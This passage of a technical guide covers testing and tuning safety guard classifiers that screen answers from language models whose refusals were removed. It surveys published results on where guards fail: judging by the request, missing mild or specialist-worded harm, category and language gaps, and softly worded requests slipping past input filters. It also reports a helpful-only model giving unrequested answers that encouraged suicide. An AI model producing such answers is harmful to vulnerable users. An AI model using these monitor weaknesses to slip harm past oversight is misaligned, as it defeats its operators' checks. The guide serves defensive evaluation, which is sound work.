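| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 |

NemoGuard and ShieldGemma use separate instructions for judging requests and answers, which largely avoids the problem. But a guard that flagged nothing would also score zero, so a low figure does not mean a guard is good. ShieldGemma's models have some of the lowest F1 scores on answers in the comparison by Lenin and colleagues.

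WildGuard evidently does use the answer, even though an alarming request can sway it. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) ran WildGuard on exchanges with seven ordinary open-weight models, first with only the request and then with the answer as well. With the request alone, 6% of the exchanges it flagged contained a harmful answer. With the answer included, 50% did.

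### How HaloGuard 2.0's developers corrected the shortcut

Lenin and colleagues first tried relabelling 19,033 borderline answers as safe. This halved the false-block rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe. They then built a corrective set of 106,043 answers in which every safe answer is paired with an unsafe one. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request in similar words and at similar length, but only the unsafe one gives real help with the harm.

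The same model writes both answers in each matched pair, because a high score isn't convincing otherwise. With an earlier corrective set that mixed writers, the guard's score on matched pairs reached 88%, but the guard had probably learned to recognise the writers' styles.

The developers also generate the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they know the exact onset of the harmful text. Just over half of the unsafe answers in the corrective set open with safe text, such as a caveat, an overview or a refusal. In training, everything before the onset counts as safe and everything from it onward as unsafe, with extra weight on the tokens near the onset. A guard can't fit these labels from the request alone, because the correct label changes partway through the answer.

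Training a copy of the guard on the corrective set made it better at reading answers but worse on the benchmarks. In an early round it scored 69.1, against 72.8 for the original guard, because its scores had bunched together and no single threshold separated safe from unsafe well. Retraining from scratch on both datasets gave 70.7. What worked was averaging the two guards, weight by weight:

$$\theta_{\text{released}}=\tfrac12\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\tfrac12\,\theta_{\text{corrective}}$$

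The released guard has a macro F1 (the unweighted average across six benchmarks) of 83.6, up from 72.8. False alarms fell by 38%, and the overall miss rate fell from 30.2% to 19.5%.

On WildGuardTest, the benchmark known to include answers from uncensored models, the false-block rate fell from 14.1% to 4.9%, but the miss rate rose slightly, from 28.7% to 30.1%. The correction seems to have reduced the blocking of harmless answers there without catching more harmful ones.

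Averaging also loses some of the corrective guard's ability to catch harm that starts late in an answer. In an earlier round, the equal average caught 47.6% of such harm, while the corrective guard alone caught 72.6%. Lenin and colleagues do not report a matched-pair score for the released guard. Even a good score would need to be confirmed on other answers, because their pairs came from the same process as the corrective data.

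### Asking which label explains the answer

LLaDA-Guard, the guard introduced in *Safety Reconstructed*, uses a different training objective. An ordinary guard reads the request $q$ and the answer $a$ and predicts a label. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that the answer is unsafe have two parts:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{unsafe}\mid q,a)}{p(\text{safe}\mid q,a)}=\log\frac{p(a\mid q,\text{unsafe})}{p(a\mid q,\text{safe})}+\log\frac{p(\text{unsafe}\mid q)}{p(\text{safe}\mid q)}$$

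An ordinary guard learns the sum of two parts. The first measures how much better the label "unsafe" explains the answer's wording than the label "safe" does. The second depends only on the request and reflects how often similar requests led to unsafe answers in the training data. An ordinary guard can rely heavily on the second part, while LLaDA-Guard's score estimates the first.

The guard hides 15% of the answer's tokens and measures how well it can restore them, once given the label "safe" and once given the label "unsafe". It repeats this with three different selections of hidden tokens and picks the label that gives the better reconstruction. Training rewards it for choosing the correct label and for reconstructing the text well under that label, so every part of the answer affects what it learns.

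When the researchers asked the same model for a label directly, its F1 averaged 4.1 points lower than with reconstruction over five test sets. The drop was largest on the two sets made up of answers, at 8.8 and 7.7 points. This comparison favours reconstruction, because the researchers had trained the weights for it. LLaDA-Guard also needs several passes over each answer, while an ordinary guard needs about one. Its average F1 is 84.9, almost the same as WildGuard's 84.8.

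The method does not obviously protect against the refusal shortcut, because refusal wording is part of the answer. About 29% of LLaDA-Guard's training examples came from WildGuardMix, where harmful answers never contain a refusal. A refusal sentence could therefore make the "safe" label look like the better explanation of an answer. Feng and colleagues did not test LLaDA-Guard.

### Does it matter if the generator nearly always complies?

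One could reply that a guard placed after a stripped model can reasonably judge the answer by the request. If nearly every harmful request gets a harmful answer, the request is good evidence about the answer. The second term in the formula above is then large for a good reason.

In the seven ordinary models that Mishra and colleagues tested, at least 93% of the answers to requests labelled malicious were safe. That figure is probably somewhat high, because many of the requests were attempts to override the model's instructions and did not ask for anything harmful. The more compliant of the two abliterated Llama models that Wuhrmann and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to 82.5% of harmful requests. A guard that blocked every answer to a harmful request would therefore be wrong more than nine times in ten behind the ordinary models, but fewer than two times in ten behind that abliterated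 one.

The argument is weaker for partial answers. A model may sound compliant but leave out the essential step or get it wrong, as the smallest coding model in the study by Carleo and colleagues often did. Blocking such answers does little harm to users, but an operator who uses the guard's verdicts to estimate harmful compliance would overestimate it.

An output filter that judges the request instead of the answer fails more seriously on harmless answers to alarming requests, which are a main reason to use a model without safety training. *Safety Reconstructed* reports that WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of the requests in PHTest, a set of harmless requests with violent or suspicious wording, such as a question about killing a mosquito. Such a filter will tend to block the answers to these requests too, so the operator will still get needless refusals, now from the guard instead of the model.

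A harmful answer to an innocent request is the most dangerous case, because a guard that relies on the request will probably pass it. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guards on English and seven Southeast Asian languages. When a safe request had a harmful answer, Llama Guard 3 8B labelled the exchange wrongly more than 99% of the time, often calling both parts safe. That figure probably overstates the error rate for plainly harmful answers, because some of these exchanges were borderline by design. When annotators rated both the request and the answer as merely sensitive, the scoring counted the request as safe and the answer as harmful.

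An output filter that takes this shortcut classifies the request, as the input filter does, so the two are more likely to miss the same exchanges. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that guards given only the request do worse on the requests a model answers, and that stacking them helps little. An output filter adds protection mainly to the extent that it uses the answer, which the input filter does not receive.

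### A matched-pair test for an operator's own generator

An operator can check for both shortcuts with about 100 requests and a few days of labelling.

1. Choose requests similar to those the service will receive, including plainly harmful ones, alarming but legitimate ones and innocent ones. Mild harms such as petty fraud are enough, because the test is about how the guard reads.
2. Get a safe and an unsafe answer to each request from the stripped model itself, changing only the system prompt. Keep the two similar in length and vocabulary, and let the harm begin after a safe opening in about half of the unsafe answers.
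3. Have two people label every answer without seeing the guard's verdict, and drop the pairs they can't agree on.
4. Run the guard exactly as the service will run it, and sort the pairs by outcome.
5. Take the unsafe answers that contain a warning or refusal, delete that wording and run the guard again. As a control, delete a neutral sentence of similar length instead.
6. Run the guard on each pair once more with a bland request in place of the real one.

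The labelling needs a rule for mixed answers. *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on safety in African languages, labels a refusal followed by harmful help as unsafe. It also separates answers that handle a danger properly from those that are harmless only because they are incoherent or off topic. These incoherent or off-topic answers make poor safe twins, because a guard could recognise them by their low quality.

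A language model is a risky substitute for the human labellers. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 models pairs of answers that were identical except for an apology at the start of one, and asked which was safer. Most models chose the one with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. Those models are now old, and choosing between two answers is different from labelling one. But if an apology misleads both the guard and the model labelling the answers, the test will count the guard's miss as correct.

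| Answers the guard flags | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the unsafe one | The guard distinguishes the answers by their content |
| Both | It is judging by the request or the topic, or its threshold is too low |
| Neither | It accepted the request, stopped responding to the answer after a safe opening, or doesn't recognise this harm |
| Only the safe one | The labels may be wrong, or refusal wording in the unsafe answer misled it |

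With 100 pairs, a score of 80% correct has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 87%. This is precise enough to identify a guard like the first HaloGuard 2.0, but not to rank two good guards.

The deletion step needs fewer examples, because only the verdicts that change matter. If nine of ten changed verdicts go from "safe" to "unsafe" once the warning is gone, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. This step also measures the effect of a stripped model's own warnings, which published tests have left out.

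Replacing the request is a useful test but a poor permanent fix. When Tasawong and colleagues hid the request from Llama Guard 3, it mislabelled 1% of safe answers to harmful requests as harmful, down from 4%. But among harmful answers whose requests it had correctly labelled harmful, the share it called safe rose from 16% to 26%. Some answers are harmful only in light of the question, so a guard needs to see the request without basing its verdict on the request alone.

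## Testing for harms the guard was not trained to flag

A guard that bases its verdict on the answer can still pass a harmful one if its developers never labelled that kind of content as harmful. The harm may be milder than the guard's training examples, or technical language may hide it. A model can also give dangerous advice to someone who asked an innocent question, and some harms and languages are missing from the guard's training. Removing a model's refusals could make any of these cases more common. Researchers have seldom tested guards on such answers from models whose refusals were removed, so most of the evidence is indirect.

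### Mild harm

*BingoGuard* (2025) grades answers by severity, while most guard benchmarks only divide them into safe and unsafe. Yin, Laban and colleagues wrote a scale for each of 11 topics, such as weapons and privacy, with help from ethics specialists. Level 0 is safe, and levels 1 to 4 are increasingly harmful. An answer ranks higher if its instructions are easier to act on, if they endanger many people instead of one, or if it encourages the harm instead of warning against it. On privacy invasion, for example, a level 1 answer discusses the threat, level 2 describes methods in general terms, level 3 gives detailed instructions, and level 4 gives instructions that someone could immediately use against a whole group.

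To collect answers at every level, the researchers trained a Llama 3 8B model on 300 harmful answers, after which it complied with harmful requests. Other chat models rewrote its answers to fit each harmful level, and human annotators kept the rewrites that matched. The researchers used 988 of the collected answers, with levels labelled by experts, as a test set and the rest to train a separate generator for each level. The generators then wrote training answers for a new guard, also named BingoGuard. In a check on 200 test answers, annotators agreed only moderately about the levels (0.53, close to the 0.50 for WildGuardTest's labels), so neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart.

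The table gives the share of harmful answers that each guard flagged.

| Guard | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 8.5% | 39.7% | 73.4% | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 58.6% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% | 65.2% |
| MD-Judge | 17.2% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 72.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7% | 69.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% | 75.5% |
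| GPT-4o, used as a guard | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 76.5% |
| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 79.4% |

The low figures at level 1 mostly reflect a difference in policy, because that level includes news reports and statistics about harmful topics, which most services allow. Yin and colleagues left level 1 out of BingoGuard's safe-or-unsafe training because including it lowered scores on other benchmarks. The misses at level 2 are more serious, since WildGuard passed half of those answers and Llama Guard 3 passed more than half. Both guards did slightly better at level 3 than at level 4, the most harmful level. The test measures only detection, so a guard that flags more of everything would also score well.

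A guard's overall miss rate therefore depends on how severe a generator's harmful answers are. If a fifth of them were at level 2 and the rest were split equally between levels 3 and 4, WildGuard would miss about 22%. If three fifths were at level 2, it would miss about 36%, though the answers it missed would be milder on average. Differences in severity could distort a comparison between a stripped model and the original. They may also explain why WildGuard labelled so few of the original models' answers harmful in Young's study, if those answers were mild.

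Abliterated models may well produce many answers in the middle of the scale, because they often keep their warnings and a warning lowers the level. *PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence from stripped models. It used uncensored models to write violations of 17 content rules, and a panel of language models then rated the answers from 1, a severe violation, to 5, full compliance with the rule. The averages for Dolphin models were between 1.95 and 2.75, and the average for WizardLM was 3.5. Many of the answers were therefore subtle, even though the researchers had asked for violations. Yin and colleagues' test answers are weaker evidence about stripped models. They began as the output of a model that further training had stripped of its refusals, but other models rewrote them to specification.

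Raising a guard's threshold is unlikely to work well as a way to block only severe answers, because the guard's probability of "unsafe" tracks severity only weakly. Yin and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3's average probability was above 90% at every severity level. That average presumably covers only the answers it flagged, since it missed nine in ten at level 1. Among 279 requests that had several answers of different severity, Llama Guard 3 ranked the answers in the wrong order for 56, MD-Judge for 70 and BingoGuard for 80. Random ranking would be wrong at least half the time, so the probability contains some information about severity, but too little to serve as a severity score.

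BingoGuard can also output a level directly, with an F1 of 78.4. GPT-4o reached only 54.3 even when given five examples, so a general model is a poor substitute for human graders. To test for mild harm, an operator should define what each level means for the service, have people grade the stripped model's answers, and calculate a separate miss rate for each level. About 100 answers per level are enough to estimate each miss rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. The operator also has to decide at which level the guard should start blocking, because otherwise a miss at level 1 could be either an error or the intended result.

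### Harm in specialist language

Some answers about finance, medicine or law are harmful in ways that only someone who knows the field would notice. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so someone who asks how to obscure haircuts is asking for help with deception. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why a general guard might let such a request through.

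A stripped model may produce more of this harm because people choose such models for specialist work and the model no longer declines to give advice that calls for a professional. Its advice may also be less reliable, since Wuhrmann and colleagues measured a lower TruthfulQA score and Fafuła found a loss of words expressing doubt.

Choi and colleagues built a test set of 2,275 financial, medical and legal items around technical terms from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote the harmful requests, an early Mistral 7B model wrote the compliant answers, and three language models labelled both. Banking professionals among the researchers checked the financial items, but no doctor or lawyer checked the medical and legal ones. The banking professionals agreed almost perfectly with the labels on answers, though they saw those labels before judging, which tends to raise agreement.

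For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 1,000 field-specific rules from over 150 policy documents. They had weakly aligned or uncensored models write text that broke each rule, and used other prompts to produce a safe counterpart on the same topic. Their set covers eight domains, including finance, law and cybersecurity, but not medicine. The table compares five guards on both sets by F1.

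| Guard | Medical answers (Choi) | Financial answers (Choi) | Legal answers (Choi) | Finance items (Kang) | Law items (Kang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis Defensive | 78.0 | 91.8 | 88.1 | 75.4 | 52.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 81.9 | 87.6 | 80.4 | 49.6 | 44.2 |
| WildGuard | 62.8 | 82.4 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 76.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 71.2 | 81.7 | 68.0 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 20.7 | 1.3 | 9.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

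Llama Guard 3 beats WildGuard on Choi and colleagues' financial answers but is far behind it on Kang and colleagues' finance items. One likely reason for the reversal is format, since many of Kang and colleagues' items are statements or requests with no answer attached. The two sets also define harm differently. Both results show that general benchmark scores are a poor basis for choosing a guard for finance, though neither establishes which guard is the better choice. WildGuard beats Llama Guard 3 by 12 points on Choi and colleagues' selection of general answer benchmarks but trails it by 19 points on their medical answers.

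In Kang and colleagues' other results, WildGuard caught 86% of the unsafe cybersecurity items, 77% in finance and 64% in law, but only 50% in code generation, where the harm includes insecure or biased programs. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 7.5% of the unsafe code items. Guards generally missed harm more often than they raised false alarms. On social media items, for example, the 19 guards averaged 70% precision and 48% recall.

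The results don't support their suggestion that small guards can be as good as large ones. They report that the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 has a higher average F1 than the 8-billion version, but the small guard's scores are almost exactly what random flagging would produce. In law, it caught 46.8% of the unsafe items and had an F1 of 48.1. Half the items in the set are unsafe, so a guard that flagged items at random at that rate would have an F1 of 48.3.

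Choi and colleagues trained their own guard, ExpGuard, on data that included specialist text, and its overall F1 on their answers is 92.7, against 77.4 for WildGuard. When they removed the specialist examples, its F1 fell by 8 points on requests but only 0.7 on answers, so its advantage on answers must come mostly from something else. It may have learned the styles of the models that wrote the data, since Mistral wrote the compliant answers and a Gemma model wrote the refusals. An operator should therefore test ExpGuard on another model's answers before relying on it.

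These results don't show how guards handle a stripped model's specialist answers. Choi and colleagues used a weakly aligned model. Some of the models Kang and colleagues used were uncensored, but they wrote test items meant to break a given rule rather than answering users.

A direct test needs someone who knows the field to grade the stripped model's answers. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) describes a suitable scale for medicine, from 0 to 5, with written examples at levels 1, 3 and 5 for each category of harm. Telling a patient to stop an essential medicine scores 5, while suggesting a harmless over-the-counter product scores 1. An answer's overall score is that of the worst harm in it, so sound advice elsewhere in the answer doesn't offset a dangerous instruction.

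When the guard misses a harmful answer, the expert can rewrite it in plain language without changing the advice. If the guard flags the plain version, the technical wording hid the harm. If it passes that version too, it probably doesn't treat that kind of advice as harmful. Wording can also matter a lot outside specialist fields. Karne found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of harmful requests that stated their aim bluntly but only 15% of the same requests when they implied it.

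### Harmful answers to ordinary questions

A model can also produce harmful output that nobody asked for. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports this in a "helpful-only" version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI removed refusals and safety-related requests from this version's training data, then trained it to answer every request. This version never had safety training to remove, but like a stripped model, it answered requests that the standard version would refuse.

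The researchers gave the model 44 prompts that might draw out malicious, illegal or unethical answers, including questions about health, money and personal troubles. A language model graded the answers, and 7% counted as misaligned. About half of these encouraged suicide and gave instructions for it, in reply to questions about how to handle a personal problem. Most of the others were unrequested insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. The researchers think the effects of training the model to comply with requests for cruelty or self-harm had spread to questions that asked for neither.

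The same study is better known for its results on other models, which were trained on incorrect advice or insecure code and gave malicious answers to a wide range of questions. The 7% figure comes from the helpful-only model before any such training, and its harmful answers stayed within a few narrow areas.

Further training on harmless data can make the narrow problem worse. When the researchers trained the helpful-only model on ordinary human-written text, its misalignment score rose to as much as three times the original level, mostly because it gave more of the same kinds of answers. They don't know whether other models would behave this way. Still, an operator who trains a stripped model on company documents should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

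An input filter can't catch these answers, because it checks only the request, which is harmless and correctly labeled "safe". Lowering the threshold enough to block such requests would turn away people who are asking for help. Only the output filter can stop the harm, and only if it judges the answer itself. Lenin and colleagues point out that an aligned model can fail in a similar way. In their example, a model answers a question about pesticide toxicity and, several paragraphs in, starts giving instructions for making something dangerous.

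The residual harm rate misses these answers too, because it counts only what happens to harmful requests. The full number of harmful answers that reach users has a second term:

$$D = N_h\,c\,m + N_0\,c_0\,m_0$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of harmful requests, and $c$ and $m$ are defined as before. $N_0$ is the number of harmless requests, $c_0$ is the share of them that get a harmful answer, and $m_0$ is the share of those answers that the guard misses. In the earlier example of a service with 1,000 harmful and 99,000 harmless requests, the first term was 167. If 0.1% of the harmless requests got a harmful answer and the guard also missed 30.1% of those answers, the second term would be about 30. If 1% of the harmless requests got a harmful answer, it would be about 298. Harmless requests would become the larger source of harm once $c_0$ passed roughly 0.6%.

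The true value of $c_0$ for a stripped model is unknown. The 7% figure is not an estimate of it, because Wang and colleagues chose prompts likely to elicit harmful answers. Models retrained on harmful answers are probably riskier than abliterated ones, since their training is closer to the helpful-only model's, but nobody appears to have compared them. The aligned original's value is not zero either. *HelpBench* (2026) reports that one in ten answers from leading models to questions about privacy, safety and security contained potentially problematic or harmful advice. *HelpBench* defines harm much more broadly than Wang and colleagues did, so comparing the two figures can't show which kind of model is safer.

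An operator can estimate the effect of removing the safety training by giving the original and stripped models the same ordinary questions, with extra ones from people who are in distress, asking about their health or planning something risky. The grader needs a narrow instruction. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) has a good example, a rubric for judging whether a reply to ordinary distress encourages or assists self-harm that the user never mentioned. The rubric separates this from failing to refuse a direct request. The expected reply offers sympathy and healthy ways of coping.

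Because these answers may be rare, the test has to be large. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of answers are harmful takes about 3,000 answers with no harmful ones among them. A language model can read the answers first if people check everything it flags and a sample of the rest. This model should not be the guard under test, because the operator is looking for harmful answers that the guard misses. The operator then runs the guard on any harmful answers found. If there are too few to estimate a miss rate, the operator can get more from the matched pairs with innocent requests.

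### Gaps in categories and languages

A model's developer decides what the model should refuse, and a guard's developer decides what the guard should flag, so the two lists may not match. If a harm is on the model's list but not the guard's, an aligned model still refuses the request. Once the model's safety training is removed, neither the model nor the guard blocks it, so a gap in the guard's categories that was harmless before can become important even though the guard has not changed.

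Even a detailed list of harms can't anticipate every service's rules. HaloGuard 2.0 follows 46 fixed policies with 2,940 subcategories, but 17 of the policies describe harmless content. When Kang and colleagues tested guards on Instagram's rules, the average F1 was 71.5 for hate speech and 27.3 for misrepresenting one's identity. Newer guards cover more. F1 on misinformation rose from 4.5 for the first Llama Guard to 69.2 for Llama Guard 4, but F1 on hate speech fell slightly between the third and fourth versions, from 77.7 to 73.4.

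Guards that accept a written policy may close some of these gaps. *SingGuard* (2026) describes one with 27 default categories, which the operator can narrow, widen or add to. *DynaGuard* (2025) presents one that takes rules from the user and had the best average score across standard benchmarks and a test of unfamiliar rules. The original Llama Guard also takes its categories as text, but *LPG* (2026) classes Llama Guard 3 as a guard with fixed categories that cannot adapt to custom policies. Removing a category that a guard was trained on is probably easier than adding a new one.

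Fatehkia and colleagues tested how well guards enforce a written policy. They wrote four policies, had three people rate hundreds of answers against each, and gave the guards the same policy text. The table shows F1 with the guards' step-by-step reasoning turned on. The last row shows a small guard that the researchers trained on examples for these policies, so it doesn't need the policy text.

| Guard | Content for under-13s | Respect for vegan diets | Regional culture | Limits on medical advice |
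|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69 | 77 | 43 | 77 |
| DynaGuard 4B | 62 | 79 | 32 | 82 |
| Nemotron 4B | 31 | 44 | 18 | 73 |
| PAM 2B, trained on the policies | 63 | 88 | 54 | 78 |

A guard that accepts a custom policy evidently may not enforce it well. Nemotron's average F1 on seven standard safety benchmarks was 76, not far below DynaGuard's 82, but it did much worse on three of the four custom policies. All the guards scored lowest on the regional culture policy, even though the human raters agreed about it roughly as well as they did about medical advice. The guards did better on the medical policy, which is closer to ordinary safety rules.

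Training a guard on policies helps mostly with similar policies. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding policy text to a guard's training raised its score on a matching benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3, but brought only small gains on two others. Long policies may also cause problems. One test set in *LPG* averages 13.8 rules per example, with as many as 91, and the guard has to find the few that apply.

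A guard's performance can vary as much between languages as between harm categories, and an average over many languages can hide this variation. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that WildGuard has an F1 of 74.5 on English answers and 71.8 on French ones, but 44.4 on Arabic. Qwen3Guard 4B varies much less, with 79.3 in English and 78.6 in Arabic.

That steadiness may not extend to languages with less training data. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guards in English and ten African languages. The researchers began with questions from 155 specialists, such as health workers and lawyers, in six African countries. GPT-5 wrote rules for each question, and two large open models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Software then translated the English text, and the researchers discarded poor translations. The table shows the guards' F1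 scores.

| Guard | How it gets its rules | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Fixed | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Fixed | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard 8B | Fixed, multilingual | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | Written policy | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | Written policy | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
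| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B | Written policy | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

The English column mainly shows the category gap, since a guard with fixed categories may have none that matches a local rule. The drop from English to the other columns shows the language gap. A written policy narrows the category gap more reliably than the language gap, although CultureGuard does well in English with fixed categories. Translating the rules as well as the conversation improved DynaGuard's results but made those of the larger GPT-OSS-Safeguard much worse, so an operator should test the rules both translated and untranslated.

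The conversations in that test came from ordinary models instructed to follow or break a rule, so they say little about how often a stripped model would cause such harm. The evidence on written policies doesn't come from stripped models specifically either. An operator can look for the gaps that matter by comparing the original model, the stripped one and the guard:

1. Collect harmful requests in every language the service supports, using the original developer's usage policy and the service's own rules as well as the guard's categories.
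2. Give them to both models, and keep those that the original refuses and the stripped model answers harmfully.
3. Run the guard on these answers and group its misses by category and language.

Each miss in the third step is a harmful answer that the original model would have withheld but the guard lets through. If many of the misses are in one language, the operator can translate those answers into English and run the guard again. If the guard flags the translations, it handles the original language poorly, but if it passes them too, the more likely cause is the category of harm. An operator whose guard accepts written policies can then add a rule for that category and repeat the test, including harmless answers on the same subject to check that the rule doesn't block them.

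## Placing, tuning and retraining the guard for this generator

An operator who knows what a guard misses can move it, change its blocking threshold, retrain it, or retrain the generator to suit it. Moving the guard or changing its threshold takes little work and is easy to undo. Retraining takes more work, and retraining the generator can bring back refusals that were deliberately removed.

### What each filter gets to check

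An input filter receives only the request, while an output filter also receives the answer. An aligned model refuses many of the harmful requests that an input filter misses. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested WildGuard in front of two open-weight models with disguised harmful requests. The guard produced 41 to 45% of the refusals, and the models produced the rest. Any operator can count the two kinds of refusal separately from stored logs, because a blocked request gets the guard's stock reply and never reaches the model.

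Karne's data show what happens to the requests an input filter misses when the model stops refusing. Karne worded each of 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt ways and gave each version to the aligned Gemma 4 31B eight times. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once, but only 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. Karne also ran four guards on the requests, setting each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts.

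In each cell of the table, the first number is the number of requests that the filter missed and Gemma answered. The second is the total number the filter missed, all of which a fully compliant stripped model would answer. Both numbers are approximate because they come from Karne's rounded rates.

| Input filter | Indirect wording | Direct wording | Blunt wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 326 / 550 | 46 / 149 | 6 / 39 |
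| Qwen3Guard 8B | 252 / 388 | 22 / 71 | 3 / 6 |
| WildGuard | 180 / 298 | 19 / 78 | 3 / 6 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B | 153 / 265 | 43 / 168 | 7 / 155 |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard lets through the fewest indirect requests, so it looks like the best choice for the aligned model. But it also misses about a quarter of the blunt requests. That hardly matters in front of Gemma, which refuses nearly all of them, but a stripped model would answer about 155. WildGuard would miss six. An operator who picks an input filter on its record with aligned models could therefore pick the wrong one. (Karne gave GPT-OSS-Safeguard the Llama Guard policy, and it might do better with another.)

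None of the four filters caught more than 60% of the indirect requests. An output filter is more likely to catch them, since a useful answer usually has to state what the request only implied. An input filter is still worth running because it saves computing time and stops most plainly worded requests. But the output filter matters more when the generator's safety training has been removed, so the operator should use the stronger guard there.

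### Checking the finished answer or checking it as it streams

Most guards judge a finished answer. The service can hold the answer back until the guard has judged it, which is safe but slow. At 40 tokens a second, a user would wait more than 12 seconds for a 500-token answer. If the service instead shows the text as it is generated, the guard judges the answer after the user has read it.

A streaming guard such as HaloGuard 2.0 scores the answer after every token. Lenin and colleagues stop the answer when one token scores at least 0.975, or when two in a row each score at least 0.70. Later low scores can't reverse that decision. The table applies the rule to three answers with invented scores.

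| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.81 | Stops at token 6 |
| Answer B | 0.35 | 0.98 | | | | | Stops at token 2 |
| Answer C | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.93 | Continues |

In answer A, the isolated 0.76 does not trigger the guard, but the pair at the end does. The rule includes a single-token limit because a harmful answer can be very short, as answer B shows, and a rule that requires a long run of high scores would miss it. Lenin and colleagues point out that such a rule can still do well on benchmarks, where most harmful answers are long. Answer C passes despite three scores above 0.70 because no two are adjacent.

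On an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, the guard takes 23.7 ms to score one token from each of 64 answers at once. That works out to 0.37 ms of processor time per token, or about 0.19 seconds for a 500-token answer. At 23.7 ms per step, the guard can check at most about 42 tokens a second in each answer. It works on one token while the generator writes the next, so it slows the service only if the generator writes each answer faster than 42 tokens a second.

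Some harmful text can still reach the user before the guard flags it. Lenin and colleagues suggest preventing this by holding back a short stretch of text before display. At 40 tokens a second, holding back 20 tokens would delay the answer by half a second, and it would hide all the harmful text if the guard flagged it within 20 tokens of where the harm began. An operator can choose the length by marking where the harm begins in a sample of the stripped model's harmful answers and measuring how many tokens pass before the guard flags it.

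HaloGuard 2.0 has two other limits that matter for a stripped model. First, it was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer answers, it scores one window at the start and another at the end, which together cover roughly twice that length. Second, it was trained only on final answers. If the generator writes out its reasoning first, the operator has to hide that text from users or test the guard on it separately.

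For the most severe categories, where even a few leaked sentences could cause harm, checking the finished answer before displaying it is safer than checking it as it streams. An operator can also do both, running a streaming guard on every answer and a slower check on finished answers about the most dangerous topics.

### Setting the threshold on the generator's own answers

A guard's default threshold comes from its developer's data. Lenin and colleagues searched for one pair of thresholds that worked across six benchmarks, and found that choosing a separate pair for each benchmark would have raised the average F1 by about three points. They kept the single pair because an operator can't predict which benchmark the next text will resemble in deployment. An operator who serves only one generator knows where the answers will come from and can tune the threshold to them. Three points is an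 optimistic estimate of the benefit, because the separate thresholds were chosen and scored on the same answers.

To avoid the same optimistic estimate, an operator needs two sets of labelled answers from the stripped model, one for choosing the threshold and one for measuring how well the guard performs at that threshold. All answers to a request and its rewordings belong in the same set, because otherwise the second set will contain near-copies of the answers used for tuning.

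One way to choose the threshold is to fix the false-block rate and accept the resulting recall, as Karne did. Estimating that rate precisely requires many harmless answers. If a guard flags 100 out of 10,000, the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. If it flags five out of 500, which is also 1%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. Harmless answers are easy to collect from ordinary traffic, and people need to check only those that score highest.

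Lowering the threshold can't make up for a guard that doesn't detect the harm. When Karne allowed the guards to flag 10% of ordinary prompts, they still let through, on average, more than a third of the harmful requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. An operator who sees recall level off as the threshold falls should replace the guard or retrain it.

### Correcting the confidence score

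Some operators want to use a guard's score as a probability, for example to have a human review any answer with a 20% to 80% chance of being harmful. Most guards are overconfident, so these operators need to recalibrate the scores first. Liu and colleagues tested several ways to do this without retraining the guard.

Temperature scaling divides the scores of the two label words by a number $T$ before converting them to a probability:

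$$p(\text{unsafe})=\frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}/T}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}/T}+e^{z_{\text{safe}}/T}}$$

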